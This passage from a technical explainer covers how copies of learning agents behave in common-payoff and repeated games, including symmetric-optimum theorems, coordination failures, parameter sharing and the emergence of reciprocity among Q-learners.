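Let u(p,q) be the payoff that both copies receive. Suppose the copies are interchangeable, so that swapping their policies leaves the payoff unchanged: u(p,q) = u(q,p). If both use the same policy, a small change in yours then has exactly the same effect as the same change in your copy's. The joint gradient adds the two effects, so at q = p

d/dp u(p,p) = ∂u/∂p + ∂u/∂q = 2 ∂u/∂p.

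With team reward, the payoff in the points game is p + q, so the own-action gradient is 1 and the joint gradient is 2, compared with −1 and +1 under individual rewards.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) uses the same fact for games with any number of actions. If x lists the probability of each action and A is the payoff table, two copies that share x earn xᵀAx. The gradient of this payoff is 2Ax, and Ax lists what each action earns against the copy. So two copies sharing a policy are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the policy is a stationary point of their payoff, where gradient ascent stops. With n interchangeable copies, the factor is n instead of 2.

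When R₁ and R₂ are equal, the ways of assigning credit also differ only by a constant factor. Pooled own rewards and joint credit are the same formula, and team reward is twice that formula. A developer can therefore pool the copies' experience in the usual way without training them to work against each other.

### Why a local optimum is an equilibrium

Gradient training at best finds a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Emmons and colleagues proved that when copies share a common payoff and all follow such a policy, no single copy can increase the payoff by acting differently.

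Their theorem states that in a common-payoff game, every local symmetric optimum is a global Nash equilibrium, meaning that no copy can raise the payoff by switching alone to another strategy, however different. A *symmetry* of a game is a reordering of the players that reorders their payoffs in the same way. A set of strategies is *symmetric* if players that a symmetry can exchange all use the same strategy. It is a *local symmetric optimum* if no sufficiently small change that keeps it symmetric raises the payoff.

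Part of this was already known. Marschak and Radner pointed out in their 1970s work on the economics of teams that the best possible set of strategies in a common-payoff game is an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one player would help them all, and the strategies would not have been the best possible. McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998) applied simple properties of such games to voters who want the same outcome but have different information. Jury theorems show that if everyone votes for what their own information favours, the vote does better on average than any single voter would. McLennan showed that these theorems automatically have versions for voters who vote strategically. But the best possible strategies are rarely practical to find in a complex game, and gradient methods search for local optima instead.

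The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a shared policy is a local symmetric optimum, but one copy could raise the payoff by switching alone to some action. Now let every copy switch to that action with a small probability ε. With two copies, exactly one switches with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and both switch with probability ε². If ε is 1%, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%. A lone switch raises the payoff by assumption. A double switch may lower it a lot, but if ε is small enough, double switches are so rare that the expected payoff still rises, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was a local optimum.

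For example, suppose the payoff rises by 0.1 points when one copy switches and falls by 10 when both do. The average payoff then falls by 0.082 if ε is 10%, but rises by about 0.001 if ε is 1%. So a small change made by both copies improves the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was a local optimum.

This argument works only if it doesn't matter which copy switches, but in the points game with individual rewards it does. If both of you are cooperating, you gain 1 point by defecting alone and lose 2 if only your copy defects. Under a shared policy, each of you is equally likely to be the lone defector, so the average effect on you is −0.5. Mutual cooperation is therefore the best shared policy, but it isn't an equilibrium.

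### Two taxis and two destinations

Emmons and colleagues call their two taxis Auto and Mobile and use them to illustrate the theorem. One group of passengers wants to go home and the other to work. Both taxis receive the same payoff, which depends on where each of them goes:

| Auto | Mobile | Payoff if they should split up | Payoff if they should go together | Payoff if they have different permits |
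|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home | Work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Home | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that Auto and Mobile go to work. If the taxis should split up and share a policy, each earns

u(p,p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p),

which is highest when each taxi tosses a fair coin. The coin toss is worth 1.5, while sending one taxi to each place is worth 2. The coin toss is still an equilibrium, because a taxi paired with a coin-tosser has a 50% chance of splitting up wherever it goes.

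If both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, the taxis should go together. The shared payoff is then 1 − 2p(1 − p), and tossing a coin gives 0.5, less than any other shared policy. The coin toss is again an equilibrium, since a lone taxi cannot improve its chance of matching a coin-tosser. A symmetric equilibrium may therefore be the worst shared policy, so the converse of the theorem is false. Gradient training is unlikely to stay at the coin toss, because any small preference for one destination grows until both taxis always choose it.

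In the column with different permits, only Auto may enter the work area and only Mobile may enter the home area. The payoff is 1 + p − q, which equals 1 for every shared policy, so every shared policy is a local optimum among shared policies. None is an equilibrium, because Auto gains by going to work more often and Mobile gains by going home more often. The theorem doesn't apply because the taxis are not interchangeable.

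The taxis become interchangeable again if each is equally likely to receive either permit and the shared policy can depend on which permit a taxi has. The taxis can then learn to go where their permits allow, and the payoff is 2. Emmons and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules before they know what position they will occupy.

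The appendix to their paper has an example with hidden information. Two robots on one team reach a resource that only one of them can use. The resource is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4 to each robot, and each knows only its own value. If both act cautiously, one of them gets it at random. If only one acts aggressively, that robot gets it, and if both do, they destroy it. The best shared rule is to act aggressively one time in six when the value is 6 and never when it is 4. This rule earns about 5.04 on average. (The appendix says 4.28, but this must be an arithmetic slip, because always acting cautiously already earns 5.) If the robots could agree that only one particular robot is ever aggressive, and only when its value is 6, they would earn 5.25.

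### When copies settle on the worse option

A local optimum can also be much worse than the best shared policy. In the coordination game from Bell and colleagues, matching on *a* pays 2, matching on *b* pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing. If both copies choose *a* with probability x, each earns

u(x,x) = 2x² + (1 − x)² = 3x² − 2x + 1.

The own-action gradient is 3x − 1, and the joint gradient is twice that, 6x − 2. Both are zero at x = 1/3, the only mixed policy among the game's three ratifiable policies. It earns 2/3 of a point, the lowest payoff of any policy the copies can share. Copies that start above 1/3 learn to choose *a* and earn 2, while copies that start below it learn to choose *b* and earn 1. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, they learn *b* a third of the time. A copy that alone switched from *b* to *a* would then earn nothing, so always choosing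 *b* is an equilibrium, as the theorem requires.

Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) differ here too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats many instances of one program as a single player who decides several times without remembering the other occasions. It defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a CDT equilibrium, the player has no reason to change its action on one occasion if its policy stays the same on all the others. In an EDT equilibrium, the player has no reason to change its action if it assumes the change will also apply on every occasion that looks the same.

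In the coordination game, always *a*, always *b* and the one-third mixture are all CDT equilibria, because they are the stationary points of the shared payoff. Only always *a* is an EDT equilibrium. Whenever the copies share one payoff, the best shared policy is an equilibrium of both kinds, so CDT doesn't recommend abandoning it, whereas in the twin prisoner's dilemma it does. But an agent that follows CDT may also have no reason to leave a bad shared policy, while an agent that follows EDT does.

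### Retraining one copy, or both at once

Suppose a developer has trained the taxis that should split up, and their shared policy has become a fair coin toss. The developer then freezes Mobile and keeps training Auto to try to raise the payoff, but it stays at 1.5 whatever Auto learns. Emmons and colleagues conclude more generally that once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, retraining a single copy cannot raise the payoff, so the developer has to change at least two.

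The developer could retrain them in turn. Training doesn't hold Auto at exactly 50%, so its policy may drift. If Auto starts going to work 60% of the time, the payoff doesn't change, but Mobile can now raise it to 1.6 by always going home. Auto can then raise it to 2 by always going to work.

Retraining both copies at the same time is riskier. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1. Both agents earn 2 if their actions differ, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. The best shared policy is to choose 0 with probability 0.6, which earns 0.8 on average. If that probability drifts slightly above 0.6, each agent would do better by always choosing 1, as long as the other stayed the same. If both switch at once, they get −1, the worst possible outcome. If they take turns, the first switches to 1, the second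 then does best by always choosing 0, and they earn 2. The paper's training methods for agents with separate parameters use such sequential updates.

### When small separate changes help

The coin toss is a local optimum only as long as both taxis change together. If Auto's probability of going to work rises by d while Mobile's falls by d, the payoff becomes

u(0.5 + d, 0.5 − d) = 1.5 + 2d².

If both rise by d, the payoff becomes 1.5 − 2d². So the coin toss gives the highest payoff in this direction and the lowest in the other.

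Emmons and colleagues also prove that when the copies can change in different ways, a local symmetric optimum of a non-degenerate common-payoff game remains a local optimum if and only if it is deterministic.

When a deterministic policy is an equilibrium, a change by one copy alone usually lowers the shared payoff. Even if some combination of changes would raise it, that combination occurs much less often than a lone change when the policy shifts only slightly, as in the proof of the first theorem. In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a copy mixes give the same expected payoff, so one copy can shift probability between them without lowering it. If some combinations of those actions are better than others, the copies can gain by each shifting probability towards its own action in a better combination.

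A game is *non-degenerate* if randomising makes a difference to the payoff in every mixed equilibrium, and if at most one player is indifferent to switching in every deterministic one. Here is a game that fails this condition, where δ is a small bonus:

| | Copy chooses a | Copy chooses b | Copy chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| You choose b | 1 | −10 | 1 + δ |
| You choose c | 1 | 1 + δ | −10 |

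The best shared policy is to always choose *a*. But neither player loses anything by switching alone, so they can improve the payoff slightly if one occasionally chooses *b* and the other occasionally chooses *c*.

A stable shared policy isn't always the best plan. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and otherwise nothing. If they all use the same mixture of *b* and *c*, the best mixture chooses *b* 10% of the time. Exactly one robot then chooses *b* in about 39% of rounds, so the average payoff is about 0.39. Always choosing *a* is simpler and better, and small separate changes don't improve it, but the robots would earn slightly more if one chose *b* and the rest chose *c*.

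### How often the best shared policy is unstable

Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of game generators, to find out how common unstable optima are. For random games, GAMUT draws each payoff uniformly between −100 and 100. For coordination games, it draws payoffs between 0 and 100 when all players choose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. The researchers left out GAMUT's prisoner's dilemma because it loses its essential structure if the players share a payoff.

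They generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. For each game, they searched for the best shared policy with ten runs of a standard optimisation method, sequential least squares programming. They also made ten runs of the *replicator dynamic*, a model of evolution in which an action's probability grows at the rate

ds(a)/dt = s(a) [payoff of a − average payoff],

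where s(a) is the current probability of action a. All runs started from random policies. Since finding the true optimum is computationally hard, they used the best result of the twenty runs in its place.

The best shared policy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of random games, depending on the number of players and actions. In the smallest games, with two players and two actions, the best shared policy is mixed exactly when choosing different actions has a higher payoff than either way of matching. With three independent random payoffs, this should happen a third of the time, close to the 36% observed in these games. None of the coordination games had a mixed optimum, because GAMUT generates them so that matching always has a higher payoff.

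These percentages don't apply directly to real tasks, whose payoffs are not random. Tasks where copies should divide the work are more like the taxis that should split up, and tasks where they should follow a common convention are more like the coordination games.

Instability can greatly reduce the payoff. In a further test on the unstable random games, the researchers changed the payoffs by tiny amounts, chosen to do the most harm, and let every player switch to its best response at once. The payoff fell by an average of 56% to 90%. Similarly, if the taxis that should split up each came to value trips to work very slightly more, both would always go to work, and the payoff would drop from 1.5 to 1.

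### How hard the best shared policy is to find

A single run found the best known solution in up to 93% of the smallest random games, but in as few as 24% of the larger coordination games, which have many local optima. The best of ten runs with the same method found it at least 87% of the time. These figures may be too favourable, because all twenty runs could have missed the true optimum. Still, they suggest that a developer who trains a shared policy only once may easily get a poor one, and that restarting from different random policies helps a lot.

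A computer can find the best plan by looking for the largest number in the payoff table, but the search becomes hard when copies must share a policy. Ghosh and Hollender proved that, for two players, even finding a symmetric equilibrium to very high precision is *CLS-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that captures the difficulty of finding a point where gradient descent stops. In practice, no known method is fundamentally better than following the gradient, although gradient descent can quickly find an approximate equilibrium of moderate precision.

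Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) that following the gradient is still enough when the symmetries exchange actions as well as players. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) builds on Ghosh and Hollender's proof to show that finding an equilibrium is also CLS-complete for a team of two players facing an adversary. According to *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), finding an exact CDT equilibrium for a forgetful player is CLS-complete even if the player never faces the same situation twice in one game. Giving many copies different labels therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case.

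### Letting copies take different roles

Labels solve the taxis' problem because they let a shared policy send taxi 1 to work and taxi 2 home, just as they let copies in a prisoner's dilemma take different roles. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent the best policy for every agent if each agent's input identifies that agent.

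Copies don't always each need a unique label. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. Guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the butlers at the two neighbouring corners. Each group of guests scores 2 points if it can get both food and drink, 1 if only drink and 0 if no drink. If all four butlers share one policy, they do best by each holding drink about 59% of the time, which scores 1.66 points per group on average. If only butlers at opposite corners have to act alike, one pair can hold food and the other drink, so two labels are enough for every group to score 2.

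Without labels, results get much worse as the number of roles grows. If n copies are rewarded only when each chooses a different one of n jobs, choosing at random succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. This is 50% for two copies, 22% for three and 4% for five. The two-copy version, known as the XOR game, is the game of the taxis that should split up, with every payoff reduced by 1. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that policy-gradient learners with separate parameters can learn to play it perfectly, while learners with a shared policy can't.

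Randomness can replace labels if copies can see one another's random draws. Suppose each taxi broadcasts a random number, and the taxi with the higher number goes to work while the other goes home. If they tie, they toss coins as before. With k random bits each, the probability of a tie is 2⁻ᵏ, so their average payoff is 2 − 0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1.75 with one bit and almost 2 with ten.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds this idea into a neural network. At every step, each agent broadcasts a random number, which gives the agents a temporary ranking. Each agent then takes account of the agents ranked above it and ignores those below. When trained on the XOR game with two or three agents, this network succeeded every time. Standard methods with a shared policy succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three, no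 better than chance. Replacing the ranking with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also did no better than chance. So the copies need a random difference that they all know about, not just random behavior.

Agents trained with this method as a pair, with three available actions, failed every time when a third agent joined them. With five agents, training didn't converge, because random play hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. The method also requires agents to broadcast their numbers, which two instances of a language model in separate conversations can't do.

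Copies that meet repeatedly can use their history instead. In their paper on symmetries, Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick a colour. They earn 10 points each if both pick red, 12 each if both pick yellow, both blue or both green, and nothing if they differ. In a single round, nothing distinguishes the three better colours, and picking one of them at random earns only 4 on average, so both should pick red. Over many rounds, they can start with a random choice among the three better colours. Each then repeats its own last colour or copies the other's, with equal probability, until they match, and they keep that colour from then on. Their long-run average approaches 12. The taxis that should split up could likewise toss coins each morning until they go to different places, which takes two mornings on average, and then keep those roles. These strategies respond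 to the past, but they aren't reciprocity because they don't reward or punish anyone.

Zhong and colleagues report that when agents share a policy across roles, learning in one role can interfere with learning in another if the roles need different abilities or have different goals, even when the agents have labels. Agents from separate training runs can also fail to coordinate. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each move left or right and earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. One run may produce agents that always go left, and another may produce agents that always go right. Agents from either run earn 1 with their own copies but −1 with agents from the other run. Copies that share only a learning algorithm can therefore fail at a task that copies with shared parameters do perfectly. Muglich and colleagues reduce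 such failures by training agents to be compatible with partners that might have picked a different but equally good convention.

### Imperfect copies and real networks

Real copies may not have exactly the same payoff, and training may stop short of an exact optimum. Emmons and colleagues show that the first theorem still holds approximately in both cases. If every player's payoffs are within ε of those in a common-payoff game, a copy that alone deviates from one of that game's local symmetric optima can gain at most 2ε. As a policy gets closer to an optimum, the possible gain from deviating also shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance.

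This bound is useful only if the copies' interests are nearly identical. In the points game, a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1, so any common payoff differs from one of these by at least 1.5. The bound therefore allows a lone defector to gain up to 3 points, while the actual gain is 1, which is enough to break up mutual cooperation.

Emmons and colleagues also name limits on applying their results to machine learning. Their experiments used payoff tables, so they don't show how common unstable optima are in tasks with many steps. The theory assumes that an agent facing a long task picks a complete plan at random at the start, whereas a neural network usually randomises at each step. These two methods are equivalent only if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. It may also be impossible to check how close a trained network is to a local optimum.

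Finally, the proof relies on moving a small amount of probability to any single action, which some policies can't do. For example, suppose a robot picks its speed from a bell curve, and training adjusts only the curve's centre. Driving at 30 works fairly well, 45 is terrible and 60 would be best. Training may stop at 30, because a small shift towards 60 makes speeds near 45 more likely. This is a local optimum for the network, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a single copy could raise everyone's payoff by switching to 60.

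## Reciprocity between copies in repeated games

Two copies with conflicting interests can cooperate through reciprocity if they play many rounds. Agents that aren't copies can too, but being copies affects whether learners discover reciprocity, because copies that share parameters change their strategy at the same time.

### Strategies that remember one round

Suppose you and your copy play the points game over and over, and you value a point in the next round at γ points now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount factor*. One point in every round is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. You can also read γ as the probability that another round follows.

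For reciprocity to work, the game must have no known last round. If it did, you would both defect in that round, because neither of you could respond afterwards. You would then both defect in the second-to-last round too, because your moves there couldn't change the last one, and so on back to the first.

A *memory-one strategy* chooses each move by looking only at the previous round. Four things can have happened in that round, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies that involve no randomness. Five of them matter here (C is cooperate and D is defect):

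| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only you cooperated | After only your copy cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat repeats the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, then always defects. Pavlov, also called *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its move after a good payoff (1 or 2 points) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1). Two copies that follow lose-shift alternate between both cooperating and both defecting.

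### How patient the players must be

If you and your copy both play grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). If you defect, you get 2 points now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, which means γ ≥ 1/2.

Pavlov punishes for only one round. If you defect against it, you get 2 points, then 0 while you both defect, and then 1 per round as before. If you had cooperated, you would have got 1 point in each of the first two rounds. Defecting therefore gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in the next round, which is better than cooperating for every γ below 1, so Pavlov can't sustain cooperation in the points game.

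In general, if a player gives up c points by cooperating and the other player gains b, grim trigger needs γ ≥ c/b and Pavlov needs γ ≥ c/(b − c). Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating in a single round only if the correlation r exceeds the same ratio, c/b. If cooperating gave the other player 4 points instead of 2, grim trigger would need γ ≥ 1/4 and Pavlov γ ≥ 1/3.

Tit-for-tat deters defection under the same condition as grim trigger, but carrying out its punishments lowers the punisher's total reward. Suppose your copy plays tit-for-tat and has just defected by accident. If you punish it as tit-for-tat requires, the two of you take turns defecting, and you get 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. If you forgive it, you both return to cooperating and you get 1 point every round. Forgiving is better whenever γ is above 1/2. So a learner patient enough for tit-for-tat to deter it will also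 learn not to carry out tit-for-tat's punishments.

Learners that explore sometimes depart from their strategy. Suppose each copy does this in 5% of rounds. Two Pavlov players then both cooperate in about 82% of rounds, because after one of them slips, both defect once and then return to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players both cooperate in 25% of rounds. Two grim trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5%, because one slip ends their cooperation and it resumes only if both slip in the same round.

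Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, worked out how exploration changes the required patience. Their formula shows that slips in 5% of rounds raise the minimum γ for grim trigger in the points game from 0.5 to about 0.57. In other games, grim trigger can also have a maximum γ. A very patient learner may find it worthwhile to abandon grim trigger and keep cooperating after mutual defection, in case its partner slips and cooperates too.

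### A shared table that learns Pavlov

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a value learner playing its copy can start by always defecting and end up playing Pavlov. Their experiments used Banchio and Mantegazza's shared-pool game with g = 1.8, where each player gets 3.60 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.20 and raises the other's by 1.80, so the temptation to defect is much weaker than in the points game. They set γ to 0.6, well above the 0.125 that Pavlov needs.

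Both copies act from one Q-table. It has eight entries, one for each action after each of the four possible previous rounds, and each copy reads it from its own side. After every round the algorithm updates the entry for the first copy's action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)],

where s is the previous round, s′ is the round just played, and max Q(s′,·) is the value of the best action after it.

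A fixed point is a table of values that are accurate when both copies act on them, which is the same idea as a ratifiable policy. When both copies use the same strategy, the only fixed points are always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Which of the three the learner reaches depends on its starting values.

The following example shows one way the copies can learn Pavlov. They don't explore, their step size is 0.1, and their starting values are illustrative. They begin as if both had just defected.

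| | Values after both defected (cooperate, defect) | Values after both cooperated (cooperate, defect) | What the copies do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.000, 7.000 | 8.000, 8.500 | Both defect |
| After 17 rounds | 6.000, 5.999 | 8.000, 8.500 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting |
| After 21 rounds | 6.497, 5.999 | 8.000, 7.993 | Both cooperate |
| Long run | 6.687, 5.999 | 9.000, 7.993 | Both cooperate |

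At first both copies defect in every round and earn 2. Their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, the true value of defecting forever. After 17 rounds it drops below the untested value of cooperating, so both copies cooperate. They now play lose-shift, cooperating after mutual defection but still defecting after mutual cooperation. As they alternate, the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation also falls. Four rounds later it drops below the value of cooperating, and both copies cooperate from then on. They always make the same move as each other, so neither ever experiences a punishment.

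The path requires optimistic starting values. With these payoffs, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above 5, or the copies will never try cooperating in that state. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above 6.5, which is what alternating is worth to a copy that is about to defect. If this value starts lower, the copies keep alternating. The theorem also sets upper limits on these two values, of 6.5 and 9 respectively.

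In a small table, the designer can choose such values directly. For other cases, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner against random play. With these payoffs, that training gives cooperating a value of 7.05 and defecting a value of 7.25 after every kind of round. These values exceed one of the theorem's upper limits, but without exploration the learner still reaches Pavlov from them in nine rounds, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

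A second theorem covers learners that explore. If the step size and exploration rate are small enough, learners with optimistic starting values reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof shows that exploratory moves are too rare, and each changes the table too little, to keep the learner from reaching one of these strategies. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's title may suggest, because copies that follow lose-shift cooperate only half the time, and the theorem doesn't establish how long the learners stay with either strategy.

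### Exploration and deep networks

Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of step size and exploration rate, the share of rounds in which a copy takes its lower-valued action. At an exploration rate of 1%, the copies followed almost the same path as without exploration. Smaller steps and less exploration made cooperation more likely, and at 20% no run led to cooperation.

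They attribute this failure to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point at that rate. But by the formula in their appendix, Pavlov remains a fixed point up to a rate of about 25.5% with these payoffs, so something else must have kept the learners from cooperating at 20%. Research on how stable the different strategies are suggests an explanation.

They also replaced the table with a small neural network. It trained for 500 rounds against a random opponent, then against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. In five runs, it went from always defecting to Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps, but by a different route. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which it had cooperated and its copy had defected, and this was the last thing it unlearned.

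The proofs depend on both copies sharing one table. When the value of defecting drops below that of cooperating, both copies switch in the same round and earn 3.60 points each. With separate tables, one copy would probably switch first. That copy would earn 1.80 points, less than the 2 it had been getting, and might go back to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues name the shared table as the main limitation of their work.

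### Why policy gradients led to defection

Earlier work found the opposite with a different learning method. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained memory-one policies by policy gradient in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round had a 5% chance of being the last, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. To make cooperation as easy as they could, they started each game as if both players had just cooperated.

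The learners cooperated reliably only when defecting against a cooperator had a lower payoff than cooperating, so there was no dilemma left. People in laboratory experiments do learn to cooperate under comparable conditions. Lerer and Peysakhovich concluded that always defecting is simple and that learners can reach it from many more starting points than they can reach strategies that maintain cooperation.

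*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* gives a formula that helps explain this for *reactive strategies*, which respond only to the other player's last move. Let h be the probability that your copy cooperates after you cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates after you defect. This resembles the correlation r, but r compares moves in the same round, while h measures a response in the next one. In the points game, each extra time you cooperate loses you 1 point directly and gains you 2h points on average through your copy's response. Your payoff gradient therefore has the same sign as 2h − 1, and favours cooperation only if h is above 1/2.

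An untrained policy typically cooperates about half the time whatever happened before, so h starts near zero and the gradient points towards defection. Two identical copies that start from exactly this policy will keep moving towards defection. As long as h is below 1/2, training lowers the probability that they cooperate after cooperation. This probability starts at 1/2 and h can't exceed it, so h never reaches 1/2. Piche and colleagues' language models, which drifted to mutual defection in a repeated game, may have had the same problem.

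Copies that start out more reciprocal can do better. For example, if both cooperate 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% after defection, h is 0.7 and the gradient makes both more cooperative. But it also makes them more forgiving, which lowers h towards 1/2. The paper proves that when all learners have the same learning rate, cooperation can't recover from a disturbance.

The paper's simulations used 2,500 learners and the same cost-to-benefit ratio as the points game. With equal learning rates, the whole population ended up always defecting. With widely varying rates, it settled on *generous tit-for-tat*, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners kept reciprocating long enough that cooperating with them became worthwhile for the others. Copies that share one set of parameters can't benefit from this, because they all learn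 at the same speed.

Unlike these gradient learners, the value learner in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments has optimistic values that lead it to try cooperating after a long run of defection. It also switches all at once, so its copy cooperates in the same round, whereas a gradient learner only takes small steps along its own-action gradient. The payoffs differ too. With g = 1.8, a gradient learner would need its copy's h to exceed only 1/9, so some of the contrast between the two results may come from the game rather than the learning method.

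Lerer and Peysakhovich responded to the failure by building reciprocity into the agent. They trained a cooperative policy on the pair's total reward and a selfish policy on the agent's own reward. The agent follows the cooperative policy while using simulations to estimate how much its partner has gained by departing from it. Once that gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, and then returns to cooperating.

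In the coin-collecting game Coins, this agent scored 63 points against its own copy, compared with 68 for a pair of unconditional cooperators and 2 for a pair of selfish agents. Against a selfish agent it lost 14 points, while an unconditional cooperator lost 56. Its partners also had a reason to cooperate, since a cooperator earned 65 points against it and a selfish agent only 32. A new selfish learner trained against this agent learned to cooperate.

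### Separate tables and the help of noise

Copies that share only a learning algorithm can also learn Pavlov. Barfuss and Meylahn gave each of two learners its own Q-table and a memory of one round. They used *Expected SARSA*, which updates using the average value of the learner's next action, while Q-learning uses the highest value. In one of their games, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting alone and −0.2 for cooperating alone. Pavlov requires γ above 0.5 in this game when exploration is rare, and they set γ to 0.99 in most tests.

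Comparing three versions of the learner separates the effects of learning speed and noise. In the first, each learner switches immediately to the best response to the other's current strategy, and at most 1 in 64 starting points leads to Pavlov. In the second, learners take small steps in exactly the right direction, as if they had unlimited data. Up to 40–50% of starting points lead to Pavlov in this version, provided the step size is below 0.1 and the learners take their lower-valued action in fewer than 5% of rounds.

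The third version learns from real samples of play, so its updates contain random errors. The share of pairs playing Pavlov rose above 80% and came close to 100% in many settings. The shares playing grim trigger or always defecting first rose and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors push learners out of all three strategies, but least easily out of Pavlov, so more pairs end up playing Pavlov over time.

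Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to learn to cooperate, while those that collected a few thousand rounds before each update needed about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn think that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between learners in a well-known early study partly because their runs were too short.

Optimistic starting values also seem to matter less here. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of separate Q-learners that never stop exploring. The boundary between payoffs that led to cooperation and those that led to defection was about the same for optimistic and pessimistic starting values. Schaefer also found that the learners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people who had played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in laboratories under similar conditions.

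None of this helps much in the points game, where Pavlov isn't stable and only grim trigger remains. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, for discount factors in a certain range, learners that adapt gradually reach grim trigger from between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points. Slower learning can raise this share when the learners are very patient and seldom explore, but the proof requires a condition on the payoffs that the points game doesn't meet.

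### How much of the time learners cooperate

Learners that keep exploring never settle permanently on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured the share of time two separate Q-learners spend on cooperative strategies. They argue that this measure is more useful for pricing algorithms because the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high.

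Their prediction is based on how easily noise can make learners abandon Pavlov compared with always defecting. To leave a strategy, a learner has to reverse its ranking of the two actions for at least one outcome of the previous round. This is most likely where the two actions' Q-values are closest, so the smallest gap between them in the Q-table is a rough measure of the strategy's stability.

When exploration is rare, the gaps are easy to calculate. If both learners always defect, defecting is worth c more than cooperating after every kind of round. If both play Pavlov, the smallest gap is γ(b − c) − c, because defecting saves c now and loses the benefits of mutual cooperation in the next round. Pavlov has the larger gap when

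γ > 2c/(b − c).

This is twice the γ that Pavlov needs to be an equilibrium. A γ below 1 can be high enough only if cooperating gives the other player more than three times what the cooperator gives up. The points game would require a γ above 2, while Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs require only 0.25.

Exploration shrinks Pavlov's gap, which may explain why Bertrand and colleagues saw no cooperation at an exploration rate of 20%. At that rate, their formula gives a gap of about 0.12 under Pavlov, compared with 0.20 under always defecting. Pavlov is still a fixed point, but noise moves agents away from it more easily than from always defecting. The two gaps are equal at an exploration rate of about 17%.

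Meylahn and Schäfer tested their prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored it using macro F1, which is 1 for perfect prediction and at most 0.5 for always giving the same answer. The prediction scored about 0.91 for whether agents would use cooperative strategies more than half the time. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

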